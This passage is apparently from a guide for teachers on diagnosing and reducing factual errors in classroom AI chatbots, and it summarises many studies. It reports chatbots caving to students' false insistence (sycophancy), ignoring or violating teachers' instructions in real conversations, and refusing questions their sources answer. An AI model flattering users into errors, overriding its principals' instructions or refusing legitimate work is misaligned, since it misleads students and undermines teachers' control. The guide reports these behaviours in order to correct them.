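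In a live chat, the student reads each reply immediately unless a tutor approves it first. The program has to finish a draft before checking it, which roughly doubles the response time, according to *SoK*. At $1.16 per claim, *DeepFact*'s most thorough checker would cost more than $11 for a ten-claim answer. *CounterRefine* needs only two or three extra searches and one more call to the model, so a similar method is more realistic for short factual questions.

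Students can also push a chatbot toward a wrong answer. Pagadala and colleagues tested prompts in which a user wrote "I'm certain" about a wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. Even when the supplied passages contained the right answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 12.6. The OpenAI model declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user, but neither response gives a student the right answer.

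A checker that works outside the conversation avoids this pressure, and it needs only the claim, the date and the evidence. Niwa and colleagues found that showing a checker the whole answer can also do harm. One Japanese model marked 54% of claims as supported when given each claim with its evidence, and 93% when also given the question and the full answer. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, were much less affected.

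A live tool also needs a plan for when the check doesn't finish. In another of Pagadala and colleagues' experiments, Nemotron had the deciding passage from the start, but in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer. It is better to set a time limit and show a plain message, such as "I couldn't confirm this date", than to show the unchecked draft as if it had passed.

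## Finding the cause of errors that remain

A tool with search, good sources and a checking step will still give some wrong answers. These errors may come from the model, the question, the conversation, the search or the source, and each cause needs a different fix. For example, a more capable model won't help much if the class collection contains an outdated book.

Before looking for the cause, a teacher should save the conversation with its links, look up the right answer, and ask the same question in two or three new conversations. The error may not come back. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but a handful of cases were clearly inconsistent. If an error comes and goes, the teacher needs to repeat each test in the table a few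 times, or an answer that was right by chance could be mistaken for a fix.

| Question | Sign | Quick test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the question contain a false premise? | The answer explains something that never happened | Look up each fact in the question | Correct the question, and tell the tool to check assumptions first |
| Did an earlier mistake or the user's insistence carry over? | The answer repeats an earlier error or changed after an objection | Ask in a new conversation, in neutral words | Start again, and offer evidence instead of insisting |
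| Did the tool search? | The activity record shows no search | Ask again with search required | Make search compulsory |
| Did it find the right passage? | The links cover the topic but not the fact | Paste the right passage into a new conversation | Improve the search or add the missing source |
| Is the source right and current? | The answer matches its source but not the reference answer | Check the date and compare a second source | Replace the source or label it with its date |
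| Does the answer match the passage? | The passage is right and the answer is wrong | Compare names, dates and conditions | Require the exact sentence as evidence, or change the model |

The first two tests take a minute each, so they are worth doing before the others. A question with a false premise can also look like a failed search, because no good source describes something that never happened.

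### A wrong answer about votes for women

In an invented example, a student asks a class chatbot when British women got the vote on the same terms as men. The right answer is 1928, but the chatbot searches the class collection and answers 1918, with a link to a page about that year's Representation of the People Act.

1. The premise is sound, since women did get the vote on equal terms.
2. The chatbot gives the same answer in a new conversation, so nothing earlier misled it.
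3. The activity record shows that it searched.
4. The linked page covers the 1918 Act and doesn't mention 1928. The collection does have a passage about the 1928 Act, but it uses the phrase "equal franchise", and the search missed it.
5. The page about 1918 is accurate.
6. The answer doesn't match that page. Under the 1918 Act, women had to be over 30 and meet a property qualification, while most men could vote at 21.

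The teacher has found two faults: the search returned a passage near the right one, and the model ignored the conditions in it. When the teacher pastes in the passage about 1928, the chatbot answers correctly, so the search is the first thing to fix. Adding search by meaning might match "the same terms as men" with "equal franchise".

The second fault could still cause errors whenever a search fails. The model had only the page about 1918, so it should have replied that the page doesn't give the date of equal voting. Requiring it to quote the sentence that answers the question might prevent such errors. The teacher then tries the repaired tool on about ten other questions, because a change that fixes one answer can make others wrong.

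### The most common causes

The best recent evidence on causes comes from questions about the news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search for 14 days in February 2026. Each day, they used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 five-choice questions from that day's stories on each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), for a total of 2,100 questions.

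Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6%, though it may have had a slight advantage on questions it had written. Grok 4 got 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. On questions from a separate day, removing the answer choices lowered average accuracy from 87% to about 71%.

GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the six chatbots in the test. Each answer was assigned the cause that at least two of the three models chose, and a fixed order of priority settled the 141 cases in which all three disagreed. The news item *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* takes its figures on failed retrieval from this study.

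| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in a form the grading program couldn't read | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused times or used outdated information | 1.8% |
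| Dropped or misapplied a condition, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Unreadable answers matter only to a grading program. If they are excluded, the first two causes account for 79% of the errors. A teacher with little time should therefore start by opening the links and checking whether the pages contain the fact.

The shares are approximate, because all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The first two causes depend on the chatbot's model as well as the search engine, since the model writes the queries and chooses among the results.

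A closed collection may produce a different mix of causes. HistoRAG, for example, did worst on questions that needed facts from several documents. A school can find its own mix by running the procedure on 30 wrong answers and counting how many errors have each cause. If the search caused 20 of them, paying for a better model is probably the wrong fix.

### No search, or the wrong page

A tool can give a plausible answer without searching. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off for the questions from the US and Canada service, the models still got 51% to 61% right, although the events happened after the models were trained. They could often infer the likely answer from training data about the people and places involved. With search on, their accuracy was 31 to 46 percentage points higher.

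Links are not a reliable sign of accuracy. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers and came fifth of the six models. Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often, in 84.7% of answers, and came third. A product's activity record, if it has one, is better evidence of a search than links are.

When a tool does search, it may find a page on the right topic with different details. This was a particular problem in Hindi, where the models averaged 79.3%, against 89% to 91% for the other five services. One BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but models found English sources that put the share at 10% to 12% and used those figures instead. Across all the Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

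The gap has other causes besides language. BBC Hindi had more local stories, which were hard for the chatbots in every language, and the researchers sent their questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages. Still, a school that teaches in Hindi should test its tool in Hindi.

Some of these answers may have been true. The answer key used the details in the BBC article, so a model that found a different estimate in another respectable source got no credit. Teachers face the same problem when they grade from a textbook that gives one estimate of a famine's death toll. Before trying to fix the search, they should decide whether the chatbot must follow the textbook or may use any good source. If it must follow the textbook, they can limit its search to that book.

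Another common mismatch was a figure for the wrong group, such as the number of male cricketers instead of all cricketers. Similarly, a history student who asks how many British soldiers died on the first day of the Somme could get 57,470. That is the number of casualties, which includes the wounded; 19,240 died. Putting "killed, not wounded" in the question would help the search and make a wrong figure easier to spot.

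### Old, false and unsuitable sources

Sometimes the model finds a source and reports it correctly, but the source is outdated or satirical. In the EBU study, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article when it told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as news.

Other sources are propaganda or fabrications. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports research by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). Limiting the search to approved sites would keep out such pages, but it would also exclude some good ones.

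Publishing a correct source doesn't always fix a chatbot's answer. From February 2026, Full Fact asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing its own fact checks, and again afterwards. The reporters worded each question neutrally, as a reader might. Full Fact reported the results in August.

The charity recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before the relevant fact check was published and six after. Five of the six repeated earlier mistakes. For example, two Gemini models continued to treat an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission, while another Gemini model and Grok used the fact check to correct their answers.

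The sixth error appeared only after the fact check came out. Grok had originally made up a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Its later answer withdrew the quotation but falsely stated that he was not mayor. A teacher who adds a missing source to a collection should therefore ask the question again and read the whole answer, not just the part that was wrong.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its test can't provide an error rate. Most of the claims involved pictures or videos, which are harder for a chatbot to check than a date. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said its Gemini website debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI objected that the test used links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These are fair objections to ranking current chatbots by the results,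 but they don't explain the repeated errors, because the same models could have found the corrections.

### A good source and a wrong answer

If the source is sound, the next step is to compare it with the answer. In the EBU study, the largest audit of this kind that the broadcasters have published, journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problems were with sourcing, including claims that the cited source didn't support. The EBU was still citing the study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

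Many of the mismatches were small changes of meaning:

- The United States had imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico to punish them for not stopping fentanyl trafficking. Gemini listed "fentanyl-related items" among the goods that the tariffs covered.
- ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience", where the source suggested that he lacked preparation.
- ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although the source named the right speaker.

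Quotations need a separate check. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often.

Other citation audits have found similar weaknesses. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical answers in which sources may not have adequately supported 30% to 50% of individual statements. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news. HalluHard's separate figures for references and content suggest that search reduces errors in references more than errors in content.

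Conditions are easy to lose in a summary. Some of Full Fact's daily questions were about rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and several models gave one nation's rule as if it applied to all four. In the example about votes for women, the missing conditions were age and property. A teacher comparing an answer with its source should look for words such as "most", "only", "until" and "in England".

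#### When memory overrides the passage

A model may have the right passage and still answer from its training data. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although it cited a White House page with the correct information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.

In the BBC News study, models overrode the evidence in 8.2% of all wrong answers, but in 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro made few errors of any kind, so its higher share doesn't show a special weakness. That share works out to about 28 overrides in 2,100 answers, and GPT-5's lower share works out to between 18 and 31.

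Overriding a source isn't always a mistake. One article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, or about 4,023 km. The usual official figure is 4,096 km, and a model that gave that figure was marked wrong, though the researchers acknowledge that the question was ambiguous.

A cleaner test is to give the model the right page, which rules out a failed search as the cause. When Walters and colleagues did this, the result depended on the model. The small Qwen3-8B still accepted some outdated claims, but the larger Gemma 4 31B accepted none.

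Teachers can run a similar test by changing a fact in a passage. For example, they could change 1928 to 1931 in the passage about equal voting, paste it in, and ask the model what year the passage gives. If the model answers 1928, it is relying on memory. Telling the model to quote the relevant sentence before answering may help. If it doesn't, the school may need another model.

A model that copies every passage would also repeat misprints. The most useful answer to an ordinary question about the altered passage would give the passage's date, 1931, and include a warning that the Act dates from 1928.

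### False premises

A small mistake in a question can cause more errors than a difficult subject. Suzgun and colleagues took questions based on real stories, changed one detail in each, and added the correct choice, "Insufficient information to answer". In one case, the article attributed a figure of 53% to the Center for Progressive Reform, but the question attributed it to the Heritage Foundation. A model that recognized the figure might wrongly choose 53%.

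Four models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service. The table shows how each did on 100 altered questions.

| | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Noticing the false detail and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Claude often identified the false detail while reasoning but still chose a wrong answer, while Grok sometimes chose the correct answer without identifying the false detail.

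The scoring was strict, because a user who confused the two organizations might find an answer of 53% useful even though it left the confusion in place. The researchers describe the results as suggestive because they used only four days of English questions and one way of inserting mistakes.

Another test, in August 2026, had more favorable results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard built questions from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed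 a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the mistake.

Both results can be right. People publish rebuttals of well-known propaganda, and a search can find them, but nobody publishes a rebuttal of a detail that a researcher changed that morning or that one student misremembered.

Mistakes in homework questions are more often of the second kind. Suppose a student asks what Emmeline Pankhurst, who led the campaign for women's votes, said when the equal voting Act became law. She died on 14 June 1928, before the Act became law on 2 July. A search for her name and the Act will find many pages about both, and a chatbot could easily answer with a quotation from an earlier speech.

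The quick test is to break the question into factual claims and look up each one. In this example, the claims are that the Act became law in 1928 and that Pankhurst was alive at the time. A student could also ask the neutral question "Did Emmeline Pankhurst live to see the Act become law?" A class tool's standing instructions can require the model to check a question's assumptions before searching for an answer.

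Teachers can easily write more of these tests from old exam papers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into statements, so each four-choice question produced one true statement and three false ones. A teacher can then write a question that assumes a false statement, such as "Why did Napoleon lose at Austerlitz?" (he won), and check whether the tool points out the error.

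### Pressure from the user

A chatbot can also pick up a mistake from earlier in the conversation or give in when a student insists. The University of Arizona news release *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (September 2026) describes tests of seven models in long conversations. When a conversation repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics.

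Some models switched between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so a student who stopped at the wrong moment would get the wrong answer. A changed answer therefore isn't evidence that the latest reply is right. But four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance, so it is worth asking once, in neutral terms, for a check.

The release's ranking of these models by how persuadable they are is of little use to a school choosing a chatbot now. The newest model dates from early 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 ranks as the most persuadable mainly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic replies.

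A model may accept a false claim even when it can identify the claim as false. Stuff (2026) describes research in which a model wrote true and false statements about a film or book, then judged them in a separate conversation. When the researchers then mentioned the false statements casually, with openings such as "I really love the scene where", models sometimes accepted details they had already identified as false. A teacher can check for this by raising the student's claim in a new conversation. If the tool rejects the claim there but accepts it in the student's conversation, the student's conversation caused the error.

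A friendly manner may make the problem worse. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested questions that included a mistaken belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Ordinary models made more errors when the belief was added. On these questions, models with extra training to sound warm had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than ordinary models. Standing instructions that tell a tool to be cheerful may not have the same effect as extra training, but a school can test its tool with and without them.

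A chatbot should not always keep its answer when challenged, because users are sometimes right. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested models with both misleading arguments and valid corrections. Under sustained misleading arguments, GPT-4o answered only 27.3% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions correctly. A good tool should change its answer when it gets better evidence and keep it when the user only repeats a claim. A student who disagrees should therefore paste in a source and ask the tool to compare it with the first one.

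### Refusing a question the sources answer

Repairs that discourage guessing can make the tool reply that its sources don't contain the answer, even when a teacher can find the passage in a few minutes. The EBU toolkit counts refusing a legitimate question as a fault, and a student who believes the reply may give up on a good topic.

Pasting the passage into a new conversation shows where the problem is. If the tool then answers, the search had missed the passage. If it still refuses, the instructions may be too strict, or the model may be missing the answer because it is worded differently. A rule such as "answer only if the source states it exactly" would stop a model from working out someone's age from two dates. The teacher could allow simple inferences if the answer shows them.

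Models can also mistake an ordinary question for a trick question when the two are similar. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning, uses some templates for both answerable questions and questions with false premises. In one setting, Qwen3.5-27B declined 13.6% of the answerable questions from those templates, compared with 1.9% across the whole test. Gemini made a similar mistake when it denied the true premise that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space.

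An average over all questions would hide this problem. A teacher can reveal it by pairing each trick question with a sound one in the same form, such as "In what year did Napoleon conquer Britain?" and "In what year did Napoleon invade Russia?" The tool should correct the false premise in the first and answer the second with 1812. After any change to the instructions, the teacher needs to run both sets again, because a change that improves the answers to one set may worsen the answers to the other.

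### From news to school subjects

Chatbots' error rates are probably lower on settled school subjects than in tests on news. News stories change by the hour, the first reports may be wrong, and the model can't have learned the facts in training. For a well-known historical event, the model was trained on many accounts, and a search will find many more consistent ones.

The EBU results fit this explanation. 47% of answers about the death toll of the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The 9% figure is still high for such a simple question, but it comes from free chatbots in mid-2025 and covers problems such as missing context as well as wrong facts. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% over about six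 months.

Some history questions are more like questions about news. A question about one village in 1643 may have a single good source, which a search can easily miss. Archaeologists revise dates and historians revise death tolls, but the old figures stay online. The best account of a local event may also be in a language that the search engine handles poorly. Failed searches and near-miss sources are therefore likely to be common causes of error on these history questions too.

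On the best-known topics, a model's memory can cause errors as well as prevent them. A model that has seen the textbook version of an event thousands of times may repeat that version even when a student has pasted in a document that contradicts it. The news studies offer little evidence on how often this happens, because the models had not learned an established version of that morning's events. A teacher who uses unfamiliar primary sources should therefore include the altered-passage test.

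## Putting a tool in front of students

A school tests a tool with clear questions that each have one right answer. In class, students type a few words, change the subject and leave when they think they have what they need, so the tool's error rate may differ from its rate in the test.

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in real conversations with chatbots that college teachers had built on Playlab, a website where a teacher writes instructions for a chatbot and attaches files to it. The study analysed 900 conversations that the intended users, mostly students, had with 35 of these chatbots. A typical user sent three messages of about nine words each. Two researchers labelled the faults in 45 conversations by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose labels agreed closely with theirs, graded the rest.

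In 91 of the 900 conversations (10.1%), the chatbots gave incorrect content, including false or made-up statements, miscalculations and wrongly graded student answers. Of the 35 chatbots, 32 had at least one file attached, such as a syllabus or a textbook, so most of the errors probably came from these, though Liu and colleagues don't report the two groups separately. Five chatbots account for more than half of the conversations, so the error rate could have been quite different with another five.

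Ignoring the teacher's instructions was a much more common fault. Chatbots skipped a required step in 53.8% of conversations and did something the teacher had forbidden in 16.6%. This affects accuracy too, because many fixes to a class tool are instructions, such as to quote its source or check a question's premise. A teacher should test whether the tool still follows its instructions several messages into a conversation.

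### Adding instructions about accuracy

Liu and colleagues then added their own instructions to the teachers'. For accuracy, they told the chatbot to distinguish between information in the conversation, general knowledge and claims it couldn't check, and not to present guesses as facts. If it lacked evidence, it had to say so and still help with whatever it could support. They also told it to keep its answers manageable, ask for one thing at a time and follow the teacher's steps.

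The researchers paid 200 American college students to try one of ten chatbots from the collection, half with the added instructions and half without. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations without the instructions and 2.1% with them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 14 percentage points.

With 100 conversations in each group, this means roughly ten faulty conversations compared with two. The students were role-playing rather than doing their own coursework. The researchers also wrote the instructions to target the same faults that the automatic grader looked for. Some of the improvement may come from shorter answers, which contain fewer claims that can be wrong.

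Liu and colleagues report in an appendix that the chatbots in both groups could see the names of the teacher's files but not their contents. The trial therefore can't show how much the instructions would help a chatbot that can read the files. Chatbots with the added instructions also gave away full solutions too early in 9.8% of conversations, compared with 6.0% for those without them.

Even so, instructions like these take almost no effort to try. A history teacher could write: "Take facts about this course only from the class files. If they don't contain the answer, tell the student so and name the file most likely to help. Never guess a date, quotation or page number." The teacher should then rerun the school's test, including questions that the files do answer, in case the tool has become too cautious.

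### A much lower error rate in mathematics tutoring

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform that many British schools use, report a far lower figure in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM is an AI model with extra training for teaching. In May and June 2025 it drafted messages to pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools, and a qualified tutor approved, edited or rewrote each one before the pupil saw it. The tutors found factual errors in five of the 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3.

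The two rates measure different things.

| | *EduWild* | LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 10.1% of conversations | 0.1% of drafted messages |
| Subject | Many, including writing, art, physics and nursing | School mathematics |
| What the model had | The teacher's instructions and usually some files | The question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the right answer |
| Who saw the errors | Students | Tutors, who corrected them first |
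| Who graded | A language model | The supervising tutors |

The LearnLM trial included at least 467 supervised sessions. Even if each of the five errors occurred in a different session, at most about 1% of sessions had one. Counting by conversation therefore explains part of the gap but leaves a tenfold difference.

The task probably explains much of the rest. LearnLM didn't have to work out the answer because its prompt contained it. It also had instructions to keep its messages short and ask only one question at a time. A chatbot explaining the causes of a war has far more chances to be wrong.

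The tutors may also have missed some errors. After the trial, they looked for errors only in the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, so they wouldn't have found false statements in drafts they had approved unchanged.

The LearnLM team describes the trial as limited evidence for subjects such as history, where many questions involve interpretation. A history teacher can't use either study to estimate an error rate. But the LearnLM result shows that a tool can make few errors when it has a narrow task and is given the right answer. A history quiz tool could work the same way, with the teacher supplying the answers and explanations and the model writing only hints.

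### Whether students notice errors

It can be hard to tell from students' complaints how many errors remain. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Smart Tutor for Undergraduate Circuit Analysis* (2025), engineering students rated an AI tutor's feedback on their homework. Of 66 responses, 91% called it helpful and only one reported errors. Another student complained that the tutor had marked an answer wrong although it matched the tutor's own answer, and the researchers filed this under "Other". Few complaints could mean that the tutor made few errors or that students missed most of them.

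Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for an introductory statistics lesson and programmed it to make specific factual mistakes about the topic. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, could use it as they liked while they worked through practice problems. They also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

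According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for those whose chatbot made none.

The 15% may understate how many learners noticed an error, because some may have noticed one without reporting it. But the low scores suggest that many believed what they read. The study was quasi-experimental, which usually means that learners weren't assigned to groups entirely at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in scores. The scores also come from practice during the lesson, not from a later exam.

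Receiving few error reports from students is poor evidence that a chatbot is accurate. If 30 of 300 student conversations with a class chatbot contained an error, about the rate in *EduWild*, and students reported 15% of the errors, the teacher would hear of four or five. This is only an illustration, because the error rate and the reporting rate come from different subjects and tools.

Many learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This works for experts but not for beginners, who know too little to notice a conflict. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Learners who trusted it less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

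Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less about statistics had larger drops in their practice scores. A school that looks only at the class average could therefore miss the students whom errors harm most.

### Why some learners gained from wrong feedback

Another experiment published in 2025, *When LLMs Hallucinate*, had a more encouraging result. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and had them work on twelve mathematics problems. One group got accurate feedback from a language model, one got feedback with errors half the time, one got feedback with errors every time, and one got no feedback. Learners answered the same test questions before and after each lesson.

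The group that always got accurate feedback and the group whose feedback always contained errors both improved significantly, and both gained more than the group without feedback. The learners who always got errors also spent more time on the task and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and so thought harder about the problems.

The frequency of errors could explain much of the contrast with the statistics lesson. Learners soon notice when a tutor is wrong every time, and in this trial they rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. In the statistics lesson, learners had reason to trust the chatbot that made the errors. Feedback with errors half the time is closer to what a real chatbot gives than feedback with errors every time, and Steinbach and colleagues don't list the group that received it among those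 that improved significantly.

The learners' task differed too. Someone solving a problem can compare the feedback with their own working, whereas many of the statistics learners were using the chatbot to understand the topic itself. A learner can also check a mathematical answer by redoing the calculation, but a student who reads the wrong year for a treaty can't find the error that way.

Finally, the tests measured different things. Learners answered the same questions before and after, so they might have improved on those without being able to solve new ones. Repetition alone can't explain the result, since the group without feedback also saw the questions twice and gained less.

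An older experiment on automatic grading, described in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), fits this explanation. In 2023, researchers made a grading program give some wrong marks. Marking wrong answers as correct harmed learning, because students seldom suspect a grader that agrees with them. When the program marked right answers as wrong, the more engaged students were less affected. A history chatbot is likely to do the most harm in the same way, by confirming a mistake the student already believes.

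Students may also make excuses for errors they do notice. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students usually explained away or played down a tutor's mistakes, whether they thought the tutor was human or AI. One AI tutor accepted a description that said the opposite of what the code did. The student realized this only after seeing reference answers, and attributed the error to AI not remembering much. Showing a reference answer after each exercise is a simple way to expose such errors.

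### How students check answers

In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students agreed that they should verify what AI tools tell them, but they reported less improvement in judging whether an answer was accurate. In interviews, some described going back to the original sources, while one student checked by seeing whether different AI answers agreed. Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because models often make the same errors.

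In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they spot made-up answers. Slightly more than half of the 96 usable comments described an impression, such as the answer seeming illogical, too long or too general. The rest described a check. About 70% of these checks used an outside source such as lecture slides or a textbook, and the others relied on the same chatbot, by repeating the question or asking how confident it was.

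Only about a third of the comments mentioned an outside source. These students were close to a degree in computing, and two wrote that they couldn't identify made-up answers at all. Judging answers by impression would probably miss many of the historical errors described earlier, such as an invented quotation that sounds like the person it is attributed to.

Students may also intend to check and never do it. A student in *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) was "open to all suggestions with the intention to fact check" afterwards. A teacher can make checking part of the assignment by asking students to hand in, for each important claim, the sentence that supports it and where they found it.

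### Shorter answers and stated uncertainty

If students don't check much by themselves, changing the tool might help. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried two changes to their chatbot in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. One version wrote shorter answers, and another always expressed uncertainty.

Learners who got the shorter answers were better at spotting errors that involved faulty logic, perhaps because less text surrounded the errors. But they didn't consult other resources more often. A false date involves no faulty logic, so short answers may help learners less in spotting factual errors in history.

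Learners whose chatbot expressed uncertainty adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effect on their learning was mixed. A chatbot that hedges every answer doesn't show learners which ones are wrong, and those who stop using it also lose its correct answers. The researchers recommend making the expressions of uncertainty more credible and keeping learners engaged when they turn away from the chatbot.

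A label that varies with the answer would be more useful in principle. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage, a note on sources or cautious wording, and others had no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

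In interviews, eight chatbot users disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

It would be better for a class tool to show what it did, with labels such as "Found in chapter 4 of the textbook" or "not found in the class files". Each label has one meaning, and a student can check the first. The retrieval program should write these labels, as HistoRAG's retrieval program does with page references.

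### Search results beside the answer

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evidence beside an answer helps people judge its accuracy. In the study, 560 American adults rated nine chatbot answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three were true, three contained a minor falsehood and three contained a major one.

One group saw only the answers. Another saw the top three Google results beside each answer. A third group got a search box with a query already typed in, ran the search and could explore the results.

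| Average accuracy rating | Answer only | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor falsehood | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major falsehood | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated true answers 0.32 points above those with a minor falsehood. Showing them the results raised this gap to 0.62 points, and having them search raised it to 0.74. Searching also made people more confident in their ratings of true answers, which gives it an advantage over displaying the results.

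Even with search, the average rating for minor falsehoods stayed above 3, the middle of the scale. This was under favorable conditions. About nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer, a rate that is unlikely for obscure questions about local history. The researchers also asked people to judge accuracy, while a student with an essay due is focused on writing it.

People rated the chatbot slightly lower when they had search results. A school that picks the tool its students like best could therefore end up with the one that makes errors harder to see.

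Links alone may do little. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people often didn't open them, and other work in which people used the evidence more when it was shown on the page. This suggests that a history tool should print the supporting sentence under the answer, with its author and date. A student reading about the vote for British women would then see, without opening a link, that the sentence about 1918 mentions an age limit of 30.

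### Using errors as a lesson

Teachers can also show students errors on purpose. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. The learners could set how confident the chatbot sounded, and the software separately showed the model's confidence in each answer so that they might notice a difference between the two. They could also send an answer to a second model to check, or compare two models side by side.

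The researchers made the software introduce plausible errors and did not tell the learners. Whenever a program classified a learner's instructions as unclear, too general or inconsistent, the software rewrote the chatbot's answer to make it false. The errors stopped once the instructions improved.

This design could mislead students into thinking that a well-written prompt produces true answers, when a chatbot can invent a quotation even in reply to a clear question. Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's engineering students already blamed made-up answers on poor prompts.

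Some of the younger learners built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose, and still called the chatbots trustworthy because they worked as intended. A lesson for this age group may need to teach the difference between a chatbot that does what it was told to do and one that gives true answers.

In *Pilot Study on Generative AI and Critical Thinking in Higher Education Classrooms*, Lamberti, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) had students in introductory computing and data science courses analyze, criticize and revise flawed AI answers. The pilot offers early impressions of how students handled the task, but it did not measure whether they later caught more errors on their own.

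A history teacher can run a similar exercise with real mistakes from the school's own test. Ten short answers, five of them correct, would fit in one lesson. Including correct answers keeps students from getting full marks by rejecting everything. Students mark each answer as right or wrong and write down the source they used. The teacher then counts the errors they caught and the correct answers they rejected.

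The errors should be of different kinds, such as a wrong date, a quotation attributed to the wrong speaker, and a real source that doesn't support the claim. At the end, the teacher has to correct every error aloud, or some students may remember the false version.

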